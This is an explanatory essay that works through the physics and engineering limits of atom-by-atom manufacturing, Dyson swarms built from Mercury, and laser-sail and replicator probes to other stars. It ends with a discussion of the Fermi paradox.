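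If nine in ten failures could be repaired, 0.7 per cent of steps would still leave a permanent flaw. A structure of 100 steps would be perfect about half the time, but one of 1,000 steps would be perfect less than once in 1,000 tries. A diamond cube one micrometre wide would have an even chance of being flawless only if fewer than about 1 in 10¹¹ steps left a permanent flaw. Useful machines could tolerate some flaws, but nobody knows how many.

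Speed is a bigger obstacle. A gram of carbon contains 5 × 10²² atoms. If one tool could place a pair of atoms every second, which is generous when the operator has to stop and take images, building the gram would take 2.5 × 10²² seconds, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ years. That is nearly 60,000 times the age of the universe.

Making a gram in a year would therefore take 8 × 10¹⁴ tools working at once. Spaced 100 nanometres apart, they would cover only about eight square metres. The difficulty is controlling them. A single motor could move any number of tools together, but at present rates about 7 per cent would fail at each step, and each failure needs its own repair. The tools would therefore need separate sensors and controls, or a reaction so reliable that repairs were hardly ever necessary.

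The tools would also need recharging. At present each molecule delivers one carbon pair and weighs about 20 times as much as the pair, so without recharging, a gram of product would use up about 20 grams of a chemical that is laborious to make. Drexler's proposed factory would recharge its tools automatically and run each device half a million times faster than this example.

### Where AI could help

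AI seems well suited to designing the tools, since there are far more possible molecules than chemists can make. The bottleneck is predicting what a molecule will do. Accurate quantum simulations can take days or weeks, and AI models trained on their results can give similar answers much faster. But such a model reproduces the simulations' errors. The two bonds that determined the carbon transfer differed in energy by only 0.06 electronvolts in the team's calculation, which is smaller than the typical error of such methods. Faster predictions would help discard bad candidates, but chemists would still have to make and test the rest.

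Reading the images is easier to automate. CBN's scientists recognise the state of a tool from its images, and Blue and colleagues mention machine learning as a way to classify those images. But the only AI they list in their acknowledgements is Microsoft Copilot, which they used to imitate peer reviewers.

There is better evidence that AI can operate the equipment. In 2022 researchers at Aalto University in Finland used reinforcement learning to move silver atoms into chosen positions on a silver surface. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee has developed an AI system that manipulates individual molecules. Sliding a silver atom is simpler than making and breaking strong bonds, but CBN's procedure consists largely of repeated aligning, approaching and checking, which software could do day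 and night.

In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, later one of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, argued with titotal about how much all this would speed up the research. Both doubted that a nanofactory could be made of diamond. Kokotajlo gave a powerful one about a 5 per cent chance, and titotal put the chance that one is possible at all at 10 per cent or less. They disagreed about whether a million superintelligences, free to work on any material, would succeed within a few years. Kokotajlo guessed that the chance was about even. He thought they could have people do the physical work, or build an automated laboratory in a year or two. But titotal expected experiments to delay them, because people work at human speed and a laboratory without people would take more than a few years to build.

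CBN's results partly support each of them. A clever rearrangement of the microscope overcame the obstacle that had stopped Moriarty, and that is the kind of idea a superintelligence might have had sooner. But turning the idea into a working instrument required clean chips, new molecules and hundreds of trials, and an AI would have needed those too.

### Proteins and DNA

The other route uses the materials of living cells, which are easy to copy in large numbers. A designer can order a gene, put it into bacteria and collect perhaps a tenth of a gram of protein from a litre of culture, which is about 2 × 10¹⁸ copies of a medium-sized protein. Similarly, DNA strands with the right sequences fold into a chosen shape when mixed in salty water.

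Protein designers have also become very precise. In 2025 David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington reported in *Science* that it had designed enzymes from scratch for a reaction with several steps. X-ray images of the proteins matched the designs to within about 0.1 nanometres, measured along the backbone. The same year, a group led by Sarel Fleishman at the Weizmann Institute in Israel published enzymes in *Nature* for a reaction that no known natural enzyme evolved to perform. These enzymes were designed entirely by computer and worked about as well as typical natural enzymes on their own reactions. AI's contribution is much clearer here than in the microscope work, because Baker's group used a generative model to invent the protein shapes. Designers can also test many candidates in parallel, because bacteria make the proteins cheaply.

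DNA is less precise but better for building large structures. In 2025, Oleg Gang's group at Columbia University and Brookhaven National Laboratory used software to work out which bonds DNA blocks would need to assemble themselves into chosen three-dimensional patterns. The blocks are tens of nanometres across, hundreds of times the width of an atom. In 2023, researchers at New York University described DNA devices that fold and join smaller DNA parts into copies of themselves. These devices were far from a factory that makes all its own components, because people had to supply the parts and control the temperature and ultraviolet light.

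These structures are soft and mostly work in water. Drexler hopes to use them to build harder machines, but titotal doubts that a wobbling biological arm would hold a tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. The microscope is certainly steadier, but the soft structures can be made in far greater numbers, on the order of 10¹⁸ in a flask. A machine that was both steady and easy to make in such numbers would need to keep its soft parts and the water away from reactive carbon like CBN's.

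## Megastructures around the Sun

Solar collectors surrounding the Sun could be thin sheets of iron, which can be made without placing single atoms, so the difficulty is making enough of them.

In June 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Search for Artificial Stellar Sources of Infrared Radiation*, suggested a new way to look for aliens. He reasoned that a civilisation whose industry kept growing would eventually want all of its star's light, and that whatever it built to catch that light would warm up and glow in the infrared. To show that this wasn't absurd, he calculated what it would take in our solar system. Jupiter's mass, spread over a sphere at twice Earth's distance from the Sun, would make a shell 2 to 3 metres thick. Taking Jupiter apart would use as much energy as the Sun gives off in 800 years. Dyson never took the idea very seriously, and in 2008 he called it "a little joke",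 according to Centauri Dreams' *The Dyson Sphere Search* (2022).

### Why a swarm works and a shell doesn't

Some readers pictured a solid shell around the Sun. Dyson replied that this would be "mechanically impossible" and that he meant a swarm of separate objects, each on its own orbit. Wright's *Dyson Spheres* (2020) explains what would go wrong with a solid shell.

Inside a uniform hollow sphere, the gravitational pulls from all sides cancel out, so the Sun and a shell built around it would exert no net gravitational force on each other. The pressure of sunlight on the shell would cancel out too, so nothing would keep the shell centred. A small tug from a planet could start it drifting into the Sun.

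A shell also has to hold itself up. A planet's sideways motion keeps it from falling into the Sun, but a shell can't orbit in every direction at once, so it would have to resist the Sun's gravity by stiffness alone, like a dome. If it were 10 metres thick and as dense as water, it would need to be about a billion times stiffer than carbyne, the stiffest material known. Thickening it doesn't solve the problem, because a shell 100 kilometres thick and a tenth as dense as water would outweigh the Sun and buckle under its own gravity.

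McInnes (2025), in *Ringworlds and Dyson spheres can be stable*, found that a rigid shell can avoid this drift if it encloses the smaller of two bodies that orbit each other. This doesn't apply to a shell around the Sun, which is far heavier than any of its planets. McInnes also didn't consider whether any material would be strong enough for such a shell.

In a swarm, each collector orbits the Sun as a planet does and bears no structural load. A collector lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre wouldn't need to orbit, because the pressure of sunlight would hold it up against the Sun's gravity. McInnes (2026), in *Stellar engines and Dyson bubbles can be stable*, calculated that a group of these collectors would normally be unstable, but a dense enough cloud could in principle stabilise itself.

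### How much material it would take

Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. The amount of material needed to catch the rest depends mostly on how thin the collectors are and how close they are to the Sun.

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) give the most detailed plan in *Eternity in six hours*. They wanted the energy to launch probes to other galaxies, and proposed mirrors at Mercury's distance from the Sun that would focus sunlight onto heat engines or solar cells. Peters (2025) considered a partial sphere of silicon solar cells beyond Earth's orbit in *The photovoltaic Dyson sphere*. The table's figure for the lightest possible swarm comes from *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* (2026).

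| Design | Distance from the Sun (Earth = 1) | Thickness or weight | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyson's habitable shell | 2 | 2 to 3 metres | 2 × 10²⁷ kg (Jupiter) |
| Armstrong and Sandberg's mirrors | 0.39 | 0.5 mm of iron | 1.7 × 10²³ kg (half of Mercury) |
| Peters's solar cells, catching part of the light | 2.13 | not comparable | 1.3 × 10²³ kg of silicon |
| Lightest film that gravity can hold | 1 | 0.8 grams per square metre | 2 × 10²⁰ kg (less than the asteroid Vesta) |

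### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg chose Mercury because it is close to the Sun and rich in iron. Launching a kilogram from its surface takes about 9 megajoules. The energy needed falls as the planet shrinks and its gravity weakens, so removing all of it would take an average of 5.5 megajoules per kilogram, or 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules in total. The Sun gives off that much energy in 79 minutes.

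The project would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. These would power machines that mine rock, refine it, and launch it to become collectors, which would beam power back to run more machines. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that:

- a third of the sunlight striking a collector would reach Mercury as usable power;
- a tenth of that power would lift material, and refining and losses would take the rest;
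- half of the planet's material would be suitable for collectors;
- it would take five years to turn mined material into a working collector in the right orbit.

A square metre of collector at Mercury's distance from the Sun receives about 9,000 watts, and on these assumptions 300 of them go into lifting. That is enough to lift the material for another square metre in two or three days, so almost all the delay comes from the five-year wait. Power would rise in five-year steps at first and then more smoothly. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years.

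A simplified version of their calculation, which uses the average energy needed to lift material throughout, gives 33 years. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Change | Years to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 33 |
| A tenth of the efficiency | 52 |
| A hundredth of the efficiency | 103 |
| A ten-year wait | 58 |
| A twenty-year wait | 105 |
| A tenth of the efficiency and a ten-year wait | 89 |
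| A one-year wait | 9 |

The plan is surprisingly tolerant of waste. Even at a hundredth of the efficiency, it would take about a century.

Slow factories would delay the project much more. Armstrong and Sandberg set no limit on how fast the mines, refineries and launchers could multiply, so in the simplified version the swarm soon doubles about every eight months. Growing from one square kilometre to a full swarm takes 55 doublings, compared with 44 if the project started with all the power humanity uses. If the factories could double only once a year, the job would take at least 55 years. If they doubled every two years, it would take at least 110. The world's stock of robots last doubled in six years, and at that rate the job would take about 330 years.

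Sandberg has since said that working out how many of each machine to build, and when, gives him more trouble than the energy supply. Nobody has designed the machines either. Armstrong and Sandberg assumed that people can eventually copy anything nature does and automate any task. They expected self-replicating machines and AI to be available "over the next few millennia", and their 31 years would begin only after that.

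### Waste heat

The most serious objection is that Mercury would melt. *Eternity in six hours* discusses how to cool the planet's core but not what the incoming power would do to the surface. Rock and iron melt at around 2,000 kelvin. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that if all the Sun's output reached Mercury and turned into heat, the surface would have to reach 97,000 kelvin to radiate it away.

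The blog post generously assumes that lifting a kilogram produces only as much heat as the energy that goes into the lift. Even then, the job would take about 850 years with the surface kept at 2,000 kelvin, and more than 13,000 years at 1,000 kelvin, which would be easier on machinery. Armstrong and Sandberg themselves assume that refining and losses take nine times as much energy as lifting, so most of the refining would have to happen in orbit.

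One reply is to use less material. A mirror made of iron a thousandth of a millimetre thick would weigh about 8 grams per square metre, one five-hundredth of Armstrong and Sandberg's figure. Building the swarm from such mirrors would cut the 850 years to about three. Mirrors this thin aren't far beyond existing technology, since Japan's IKAROS spacecraft flew in 2010 with a plastic sail 7.5 thousandths of a millimetre thick. Sandberg now prefers very light foil too, and would take the material from the largest asteroids, where mining operations could be far apart and radiate their heat separately.

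But mirrors are the easiest part to make lighter. Each square metre also needs equipment to turn 9,000 watts of sunlight into 3,000 watts of power and beam it away. The original plan leaves at most 3.9 kilograms for this equipment, or about 770 watts per kilogram. Good solar arrays on today's spacecraft produce roughly 100 watts per kilogram at Earth's distance from the Sun, and sunlight at Mercury is nearly seven times as strong, so the target is demanding but not absurd. Making the equipment hundreds of times lighter than that would need a new design that nobody has produced.

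### Collisions

Billions of collectors crossing each other's paths at tens of kilometres per second would need constant steering. In *Ground to Dust*, Lacki (2025) calculated that if the steering failed and the orbits became random, a collector in a full swarm at Earth's distance from the Sun would last about two months on average before its first collision. But fragments from the earliest collisions would smash more collectors, and he estimated that this chain reaction could destroy the whole swarm in a little over two days.

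Armstrong and Sandberg thought steering was a minor problem, because the collectors would have plenty of energy for course corrections and engineers have already worked out reasonable sets of orbits. That may be right for a well-run swarm, but Lacki's result means that the swarm could never be left unattended, and that a war or a software fault lasting a few days could destroy it.

### Silicon, silver and Earth's climate

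Solar cells would face material shortages that iron mirrors mostly avoid. Peters's sphere would generate 4 per cent of the Sun's output, about an eighth as much as Armstrong and Sandberg's swarm, but would need nearly as much material as their mirrors. Mercury couldn't supply enough silicon, because silicate rock makes up about 30 per cent of the planet, or 10²³ kilograms, and only about a quarter of that is silicon. Today's panels also use roughly 10 milligrams of silver per watt for their electrical contacts. At that rate the sphere would need hundreds of times more silver than the Earth contains, so its builders would have to use a more common metal.

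Peters put his cells so far out partly to protect life on Earth. He found that a sphere of solar cells would have to extend beyond Earth's orbit to stay cool enough to work well without making Earth uninhabitable. His partial sphere would still warm Earth, but by less than 3°C.

A complete swarm at Mercury's distance would block Earth's sunlight. To let it through, the collectors could turn edge-on whenever they passed between Earth and the Sun. Only about one in 70,000 would need to do this at any moment. But the energy the others collected would still end up as heat. If the swarm radiated it evenly in all directions, Earth would receive about twice as much energy as it does now, enough for the 50°C of warming worked out earlier. To avoid this, the swarm's owner would have to point the radiators away from Earth, an extra effort it would have no reason to make unless it cared about Earth.

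### Star-sized computers and star lifting

In Robert Bradbury's design for a Matrioshka brain, nested swarms of computers surround the star, and each swarm runs on the heat given off by the one inside it. *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop* (2026), a report on a meeting about such machines, notes that cold computers use less energy, but a hot, compact swarm gets more computing out of each kilogram. Even if the swarm were as close to the Sun as Mercury, a signal would take more than six minutes to cross it. These are calculations about heat and area, and nobody has designed a processor that could work in such a swarm, repair itself and be made from planetary rock. The swarms therefore have a much weaker design basis than plain collectors.

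Star lifting would take material from the Sun. *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) proposes using a swarm built from Mercury to focus light on a small patch of the Sun and drive gas off its surface. In a computer simulation, removing 5 × 10¹⁹ kilograms a year kept Earth in the habitable zone for another 9.2 billion years instead of 1.7 billion. Lifting that much gas out of the Sun's gravity would take less than a thousandth of the Sun's output, so energy is no obstacle. But the simulation subtracts the mass each year without testing whether focused light could remove it or how anyone would collect it. Taking the whole Sun apart would be slow, because it would need as much energy as the Sun emits in tens of millions of years.

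### Searches around other stars

A working swarm around another star would prove that one can be built, and Dyson's infrared test is a practical way to look for one. A 2009 search of data from the IRAS satellite could have detected a complete sphere around any of about a million Sun-like stars. Wright reports that it found four good candidates, all probably distant red giants, which are large, cool stars that also glow in the infrared.

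In 2024 a Swedish-led team called Project Hephaistos checked about five million stars and picked out seven with unexplained infrared light. All seven were small, faint stars called red dwarfs. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, says their light could be interpreted as a sign of partly built Dyson spheres. Tongtian Ren, Michael Garrett and Andrew Siemion soon found radio sources close to three of the seven and argued that dusty galaxies far behind the stars were producing the extra infrared. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of one source, which looked like a giant black hole pulling in matter at the centre of a distant galaxy. The other candidates need the same kind of check, but background galaxies are common enough to explain all seven.

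These failures don't show that swarms are impossible. There may be no swarm-building aliens nearby, or their swarms may not have lasted. *Dust to Dust* (2026) estimates that even a sparse swarm of planet-sized objects around a star like the Sun would last only about a million years without steering. *Micron-Scale Technosignatures* suggests looking in lunar soil for dust from ruined swarms, although a cubic metre of soil would reveal little about the thinnest swarms.

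### Data centres in orbit

Data centres in orbit are the nearest thing to a Dyson swarm that companies are working on. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan to run its AI chips on solar-powered satellites, and said it would launch two prototypes with the satellite company Planet by early 2027. If each prototype drew 10 kilowatts, the two would use about 5 × 10⁻²³ of the Sun's output.

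In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, which it described as a first step towards a Type II civilisation. It also asked the regulator to waive the usual launch deadlines. If each satellite drew 100 kilowatts, the million would use 100 gigawatts, or one part in 4 × 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Matching that output would take another 52 doublings. The Mercury plan is fast because the power it collects is used to build more collectors. SpaceX's satellites would lack this feedback, because the company would build them on Earth and launch them by rocket.

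## Travel to other stars and galaxies

Armstrong and Sandberg proposed using their swarm's power to launch spacecraft to other galaxies. Under known physics, no spacecraft can travel faster than light, however intelligent its builder. The nearest star, Proxima Centauri, is 4.2 light-years away, so an AI on Earth would wait about eight and a half years for a reply from a machine there. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, and the nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is 2.5 million light-years away.

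The expansion of space puts most galaxies out of reach. Distant galaxies are moving apart ever faster, so a spacecraft sent towards a remote one may never reach it. Armstrong and Sandberg calculated that a probe launched today at half the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 4 billion light-years away. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, the limit would be 13 billion light-years. About 4 billion bright galaxies lie within that distance, or 2 per cent of those in the observable universe. Even light sent today would reach only about 5 per cent of them.

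Physicists have published schemes for faster-than-light travel, but none counts as a design. In 1994 Miguel Alcubierre showed that the equations of general relativity permit a bubble of space that carries a ship along faster than light. He chose the bubble's shape and then worked out what would produce it. It would require matter with negative energy, in amounts that nobody has seen or knows how to make. Under relativity, faster-than-light travel would also let people send messages into the past. A version published in 2024 needs no negative energy, but it travels slower than light.

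### Energy and fuel

A kilogram moving at 20 per cent of the speed of light has 1.9 × 10¹⁵ joules of kinetic energy, about as much energy as humanity uses in a minute and a half. At 50 per cent it has 1.4 × 10¹⁶ joules, or nearly 12 minutes' worth. Accelerating a 1,000-tonne ship to 20 per cent of light speed would take three years of humanity's energy use, even if none were wasted.

A rocket needs far more, because it has to accelerate the fuel it will burn later. According to the rocket equation, its mass before a burn divided by its mass afterwards is *e* (about 2.72) raised to the power Δ*v*/*v*ₑ, where Δ*v* is the change in speed and *v*ₑ is the exhaust speed. Each time the required change in speed increases by one exhaust speed, the starting mass is multiplied by about 2.72. The table shows how many kilograms a rocket must start with for each kilogram left at the end. The figures include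 relativistic effects and use Armstrong and Sandberg's exhaust speeds for the nuclear and antimatter engines.

| Engine | Exhaust speed | Change of 20% of light speed | Change of 50% | Change of 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 4.5 km/s | 10⁵⁹⁰⁰ | 10¹⁵⁹⁰⁰ | 10³¹⁸⁰⁰ |
| Fission | 4% of light speed | 165 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Fusion | 8% | 11 | 680 | 450,000 |
| Antimatter | 57% | 1.4 | 2.6 | 7 |

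Chemical rockets can't reach these speeds because they would need more propellant than the observable universe's roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms could supply. Nobody has built the other engines in the table. In the 1960s, American engineers tested rockets that used a fission reactor to heat hydrogen, and the exhaust left at about 8 kilometres per second. The table's fission figure is more than a thousand times higher because it assumes nearly all the uranium's energy goes into the exhaust.

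Existing engines could take a craft to another star, but very slowly. In September 2026 a nonprofit, the Fermi Explorer Mission, announced that it hopes to launch a small craft towards Alpha Centauri, the group of three stars that includes Proxima, by the end of 2029. The Brighter Side of News' *Humanity could start an 80,000-year journey to Alpha Centauri in 2029* reports that the craft would use solar panels and an electric thruster, leave the solar system at about 24 kilometres per second, and take 73,000 to 80,000 years to arrive. An AI-assisted physics system found the route, which dips repeatedly towards the Sun, where the panels collect more power. This planning is useful, but a craft at 20 per cent of the speed of light would travel 2,500 times faster.

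A light sail avoids the rocket equation because it doesn't carry its engine. Light pushes on any mirror it bounces off, so a powerful laser can propel a thin reflective sheet from a distance. A beam of power *P* pushes a perfect mirror with a force of 2*P*/*c*, where *c* is the speed of light. A 100-gigawatt beam would therefore exert about 670 newtons, roughly the weight of an adult. That force would hardly move a large ship, but it would accelerate a two-gram craft at about 34,000 times the Earth's gravity.

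### Stopping at the other end

A craft travelling at 20 per cent of the speed of light covers the distance from the Earth to the Sun in 42 minutes, so unless it can brake, it gets only a brief look at its destination. A laser at home can't slow it down by shining on it directly, because the beam pushes it away. The physicist Robert Forward proposed using a detachable mirror to reflect the beam back onto the craft, but the laser would have to stay focused over light-years.

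If a rocket uses the same kind of engine to speed up and slow down, its overall mass ratio is the square of the one in the table. A fusion rocket that goes from rest to half the speed of light and back to rest would start with about 460,000 kilograms for each kilogram that arrives.

Other braking methods use what is available at the destination. A magnetic sail, a large superconducting loop, would drag against the thin charged gas between the stars. In 2017 René Heller and Michael Hippke calculated that a very large, lightweight sail could brake using the light and gravity of Alpha Centauri's two bigger stars. But it could arrive no faster than 4.6 per cent of the speed of light, so the journey would take about 95 years.

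### Breakthrough Starshot

The most developed plan for a small interstellar probe is Breakthrough Starshot, which would pass its target without stopping. The investor Yuri Milner announced the project in 2016 and pledged $100 million for research. James Benford, who led its sail team for several years, describes the current design in *Starshot Is a Success (Part II)* (2026). A hundred million small lasers on the ground would combine into one 100-gigawatt beam and push a sail about 5 metres wide for ten minutes. The craft would reach 20 per cent of the speed of light, pass Alpha Centauri about 20 years later and send back 100 kilobytes of data. If it weighed two grams, its kinetic energy would be about 6 per cent of the beam's energy.

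The laser array is about five orders of magnitude beyond present technology in size and power. Scientific American's *How a Billionaire’s Plan to Reach Another Star Fell Apart* reports that researchers have combined tens of lasers in a laboratory, and that correcting the beam for air turbulence would take millions of adjustments a second. At today's price of roughly $100 per watt, the lasers would cost $10 trillion. The planners need a price of one to five cents per watt, which would cut the total to between $1 billion and $5 billion.

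The sail also has to stay on the beam. An ordinary flat mirror would slide off, but fine patterns on the sail's surface can redirect the light so that it pushes the sail back to the centre. Researchers at Texas A&M University have lifted and steered microscopic patterned devices with a laser, according to Universe Today's *Could Light Alone Get Us to Another Star?*. Starshot's engineers have assembled pieces of sail material a few millimetres across, but they need material metres across.

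Accounts of the project's fate differ. Its director, Pete Worden, told Scientific American that it was "on hold", and Philip Lubin, the physicist whose ideas inspired it, estimated that it had spent only about $4.5 million. In *Starshot Is a Success (Part I)* (2026), Benford says that the project spent $25 million and paused in 2024 after completing its first phase, a search for fatal flaws. He says the search found none, though the solutions are still concepts that need experiments. The final report has not been published, so outsiders can't check either account.

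Lubin expects a launch to take 30 to 50 years of hard work. AI could speed up the design of sails and control systems, and perhaps the manufacture of lasers. But at these speeds the builders would wait at least 24 years after launch to learn whether the first probe had worked, and any mistake that showed up only at Alpha Centauri would add another 24.

### Dust

In *The interaction of relativistic spacecrafts with the interstellar medium* (2016), Hoang, Lazarian and colleagues calculated how gas and dust on the way to Alpha Centauri would damage such a probe. They modelled a needle-shaped craft a few centimetres long. At 20 per cent of the speed of light, each speck of dust explodes on impact and leaves a crater. Over the whole journey, the impacts would wear away at least 0.5 millimetres of the front surface, and perhaps 1.5 millimetres.

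They recommend a graphite shield 1 to 3 millimetres thick. At 3 millimetres thick, a shield for the end of a needle 3 millimetres wide would weigh about 0.06 grams, but one covering a 5-metre sail would weigh more than 130 kilograms. They therefore suggest folding the sail behind the shield after launch, while Benford would turn the sail edge-on.

A grain about 15 micrometres in radius would hit with the energy of nearly 20 grams of explosive and destroy a one-gram craft. Using a standard model of interstellar dust, Hoang and colleagues put the chance of hitting one at 10⁻⁵⁰. That estimate is unreliable because spacecraft and radar have detected far more large grains near the Sun than the model predicts. Based on measured rates, the chance of hitting a grain larger than 10 micrometres is still only about 1 in 12 million.

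A follow-up paper, *Electromagnetic forces on a relativistic spacecraft in the interstellar medium* (2017), found that the craft picks up electric charge as it flies, and that the magnetic field between the stars could then turn it sideways, exposing its unshielded side. Dust looks manageable if the craft can keep pointing forwards, but nobody has tested a shield against grains moving this fast.

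### People and machines

Carrying people makes all of this much harder. Nobody could survive the acceleration of a Starshot launch. At a comfortable one *g*, reaching 20 per cent of the speed of light would take 71 days, and the laser would have to stay focused on the ship over about 1,200 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The ship would also need food, air and heavy shielding. *Radiation conditions in relativistic interstellar flight* (2020) points out that electronics need shielding too, but a machine can pack its electronics tightly behind a small shield.

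AI would remove the main disadvantage of sending machines, which is that they need instructions from Earth. A probe at Alpha Centauri couldn't wait more than eight years for an answer every time something broke. An AI on board could decide for itself what to do. It could also switch itself off for most of the journey and receive improved software by radio after it arrived, and it wouldn't need to return to Earth.

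Adam Becker argues in *More Everything Forever* that even settling Mars is a fantasy. Mars has almost no air, its soil is poisonous and its surface gets far too much radiation. He points out that Earth was a better place to live even just after the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith write in *A City on Mars* (2023) that nobody knows whether people can have healthy children in low gravity. The novelist Charles Stross has estimated that maintaining a modern technological economy takes at least 100 million people, far more than anyone plans to send. Sealed habitats also have a poor record. In 1991, eight people shut themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona, and the oxygen fell from 21 per cent to about 14 before the managers pumped in more.

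Defenders of settlement reply that people needn't live on a planet's surface. A rotating habitat could imitate the Earth's gravity, several metres of rock would stop most radiation, and robots could do the work of Stross's 100 million people. Becker's argument is convincing against plans for a self-sufficient Martian city within a few decades. It is much weaker against proposals for machines to build the habitats before anybody arrives, and it hardly applies to probes with no people aboard.

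### Six hours of sunlight

Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would carry only machines. Each would contain a replicator, a device that lands on an asteroid or planet, builds an industry from local materials and makes more probes. A fixed launcher, such as an electromagnetic gun or a laser, would accelerate the probe, so it would carry fuel only for braking. The launcher would send probes directly to every reachable galaxy, and the replicators would then spread from star to star within each one.

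"Eternity in Six Hours" considers two sizes of replicator. The larger, based on a detailed 1980 design by Robert Freitas, weighs 500 tonnes and would take 500 years to copy itself. The smaller weighs 30 grams and has no design. The paper justifies the smaller size by noting that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree, and that a few grams of something as compact as DNA could store all the software and blueprints.

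The launch times in the table are based on the assumptions that a swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into usable power and that the launcher wastes half of that power.

| Braking method | Launch speed | Mass of each probe (30 g replicator) | Probes per galaxy | Launch time, 30 g | Launch time, 500 t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% of light speed | 35 t | 2 | 30 minutes | 938 years |
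| Fusion | 80% | 15 t | 2 | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 40 | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 40 | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The famous six-hour figure is for fusion, which needs the most energy of the four options. The antimatter figure depends on factories making antimatter with almost no waste, which is far beyond anything physicists can do. The probes without brakes would rely on the expansion of space to gradually slow them relative to the galaxies around them. That helps only at very distant galaxies, and the probes would fly straight through nearer ones.

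Sending extra probes can make up for losses to collisions. If a probe with cross-section *A* travels a distance *d* through space with ρ dangerous grains per unit volume, it will hit *dA*ρ of them on average, and one probe in e^(*dA*ρ) will get through. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, about one probe in 31 would reach the furthest galaxies. Forty probes would have roughly a 73 per cent chance of at least one arriving, so Armstrong and Sandberg overstate the odds when they say forty would guarantee an arrival. They rightly call the dust and the rockets' efficiency the most vulnerable parts of the plan. Ten times as many dangerous grains would raise the number of probes needed for each of the furthest galaxies to about 10¹⁵. Halving the fission rocket's efficiency would increase its starting mass from 31 tonnes to nearly 10,000.

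The collision estimate also assumes that every probe can fold itself into a cross-section of one square centimetre. A 15-tonne fusion probe that narrow would be 150 kilometres long if it were as dense as water. Under the same dust model, a probe with a more practical cross-section of one square metre would be hit about 3,000 times on the way to the furthest galaxies, and each hit would be at least as powerful as a hand grenade. A probe that large could carry shields and repair itself, but nobody has worked out how.

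Some of the fuel would also decay during the journey. The fusion figures are based on a mixture of deuterium and tritium, and half of any tritium decays every 12 years. Helium-3, which is stable, could replace the tritium but is harder to fuse. The fission probe's supply of uranium-235 would halve every 700 million years, which is too fast for a journey of two billion years.

### Thirty grams of industry

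The replicator is the least certain part of the plan. An acorn makes wood from the soil, air and water around it, but a replicator on an asteroid would have to find and purify dozens of elements, make chips, motors and mirrors, and then build a launcher that could fire new probes at a large fraction of the speed of light. NASA's engineers couldn't show that even their proposed 100-tonne lunar factory would make all its own parts.

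The energy needed for a first trip to a nearby star depends heavily on the replicator's mass. If the probe travels at 20 per cent of the speed of light and brakes with a fusion rocket, launching a 30-gram replicator would take about as much energy as humanity uses in a minute, while a 500-tonne replicator would take 33 years' worth.

Size matters less for a civilisation that already has a swarm. Even 11,400 years is short compared with a journey of a billion years or more, so the claim that such a civilisation would have the resources to reach other galaxies doesn't depend on the acorn. The claim does require a package of some size that still works when it arrives and can rebuild a whole industry without help. Armstrong and Sandberg argue that if a probe's contents can lie inert for a trip between stars, they can probably do so for a trip between galaxies. But the oldest working spacecraft,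 the Voyagers, left the Earth in 1977, and a billion years is about 20 million times as long as they have been flying.

### The empty sky

If such probes are possible, other civilisations could have sent them here. Armstrong and Sandberg count 2.6 million galaxies from which a probe launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us by now. They think several motives could lead to a launch, including escaping a dominant group or claiming galaxies before a rival does. Yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations. This puzzle is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who is said to have asked where everybody was.

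Robin Hanson and three colleagues offer one answer in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). They call civilisations "loud" if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy. In the model, each starts at a random place and time and grows until it meets another. The paper uses this to explain why humans seem to have appeared early, given that the universe is under 14 billion years old and many stars will shine for trillions of years. If loud civilisations will soon fill the universe, anyone who evolves in empty space has to do so early. We wouldn't see them yet because they expand at close to the speed of light, so they arrive soon after the first light from their expansion does.

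In the model, we first meet an alien civilisation between 200 million and 2 billion years from now. If Anyone Builds It cites the paper to support its ending, in which an AI from Earth meets aliens after hundreds of millions of years. But humans are early in the universe's history only if small, long-lived stars can host civilisations, and violent flares may prevent that. The model also assumes that fast expansion is possible, so it can't be used as evidence for that claim.

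Aliens might also be here or nearby without our noticing. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines could spread through space without making large visible changes. If so, the empty sky rules out only expansion that does make such changes. This explains the empty sky only if every expanding civilisation avoids making them, because a single exception within range would visibly change the sky.

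Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and the philosopher Toby Ord offer a simpler answer in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). They argue that people expect other civilisations because they multiply best guesses for a series of uncertain factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet. Suppose there are 100 billion stars and nine factors, each with a best guess of one in ten. The average number of civilisations is then 100, and an empty galaxy looks almost impossible. But if each factor is equally likely to be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still 100, yet the galaxy is empty about a fifth of the time, because a few very low factors can bring the total close to zero. Using realistic ranges, they found a 39 to 85 per cent chance that we are alone in the observable universe.

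On those figures, the silence is only modest evidence that interstellar probes are not feasible. Suppose someone thought there was a 50 per cent chance that such probes were feasible and that, if they were, any other civilisation would certainly have used them and been visible to us. Since we see no other civilisations, they should lower their estimate to between 28 and 46 per cent. Someone who was sure that the universe was full of civilisations would have to lower it much further.

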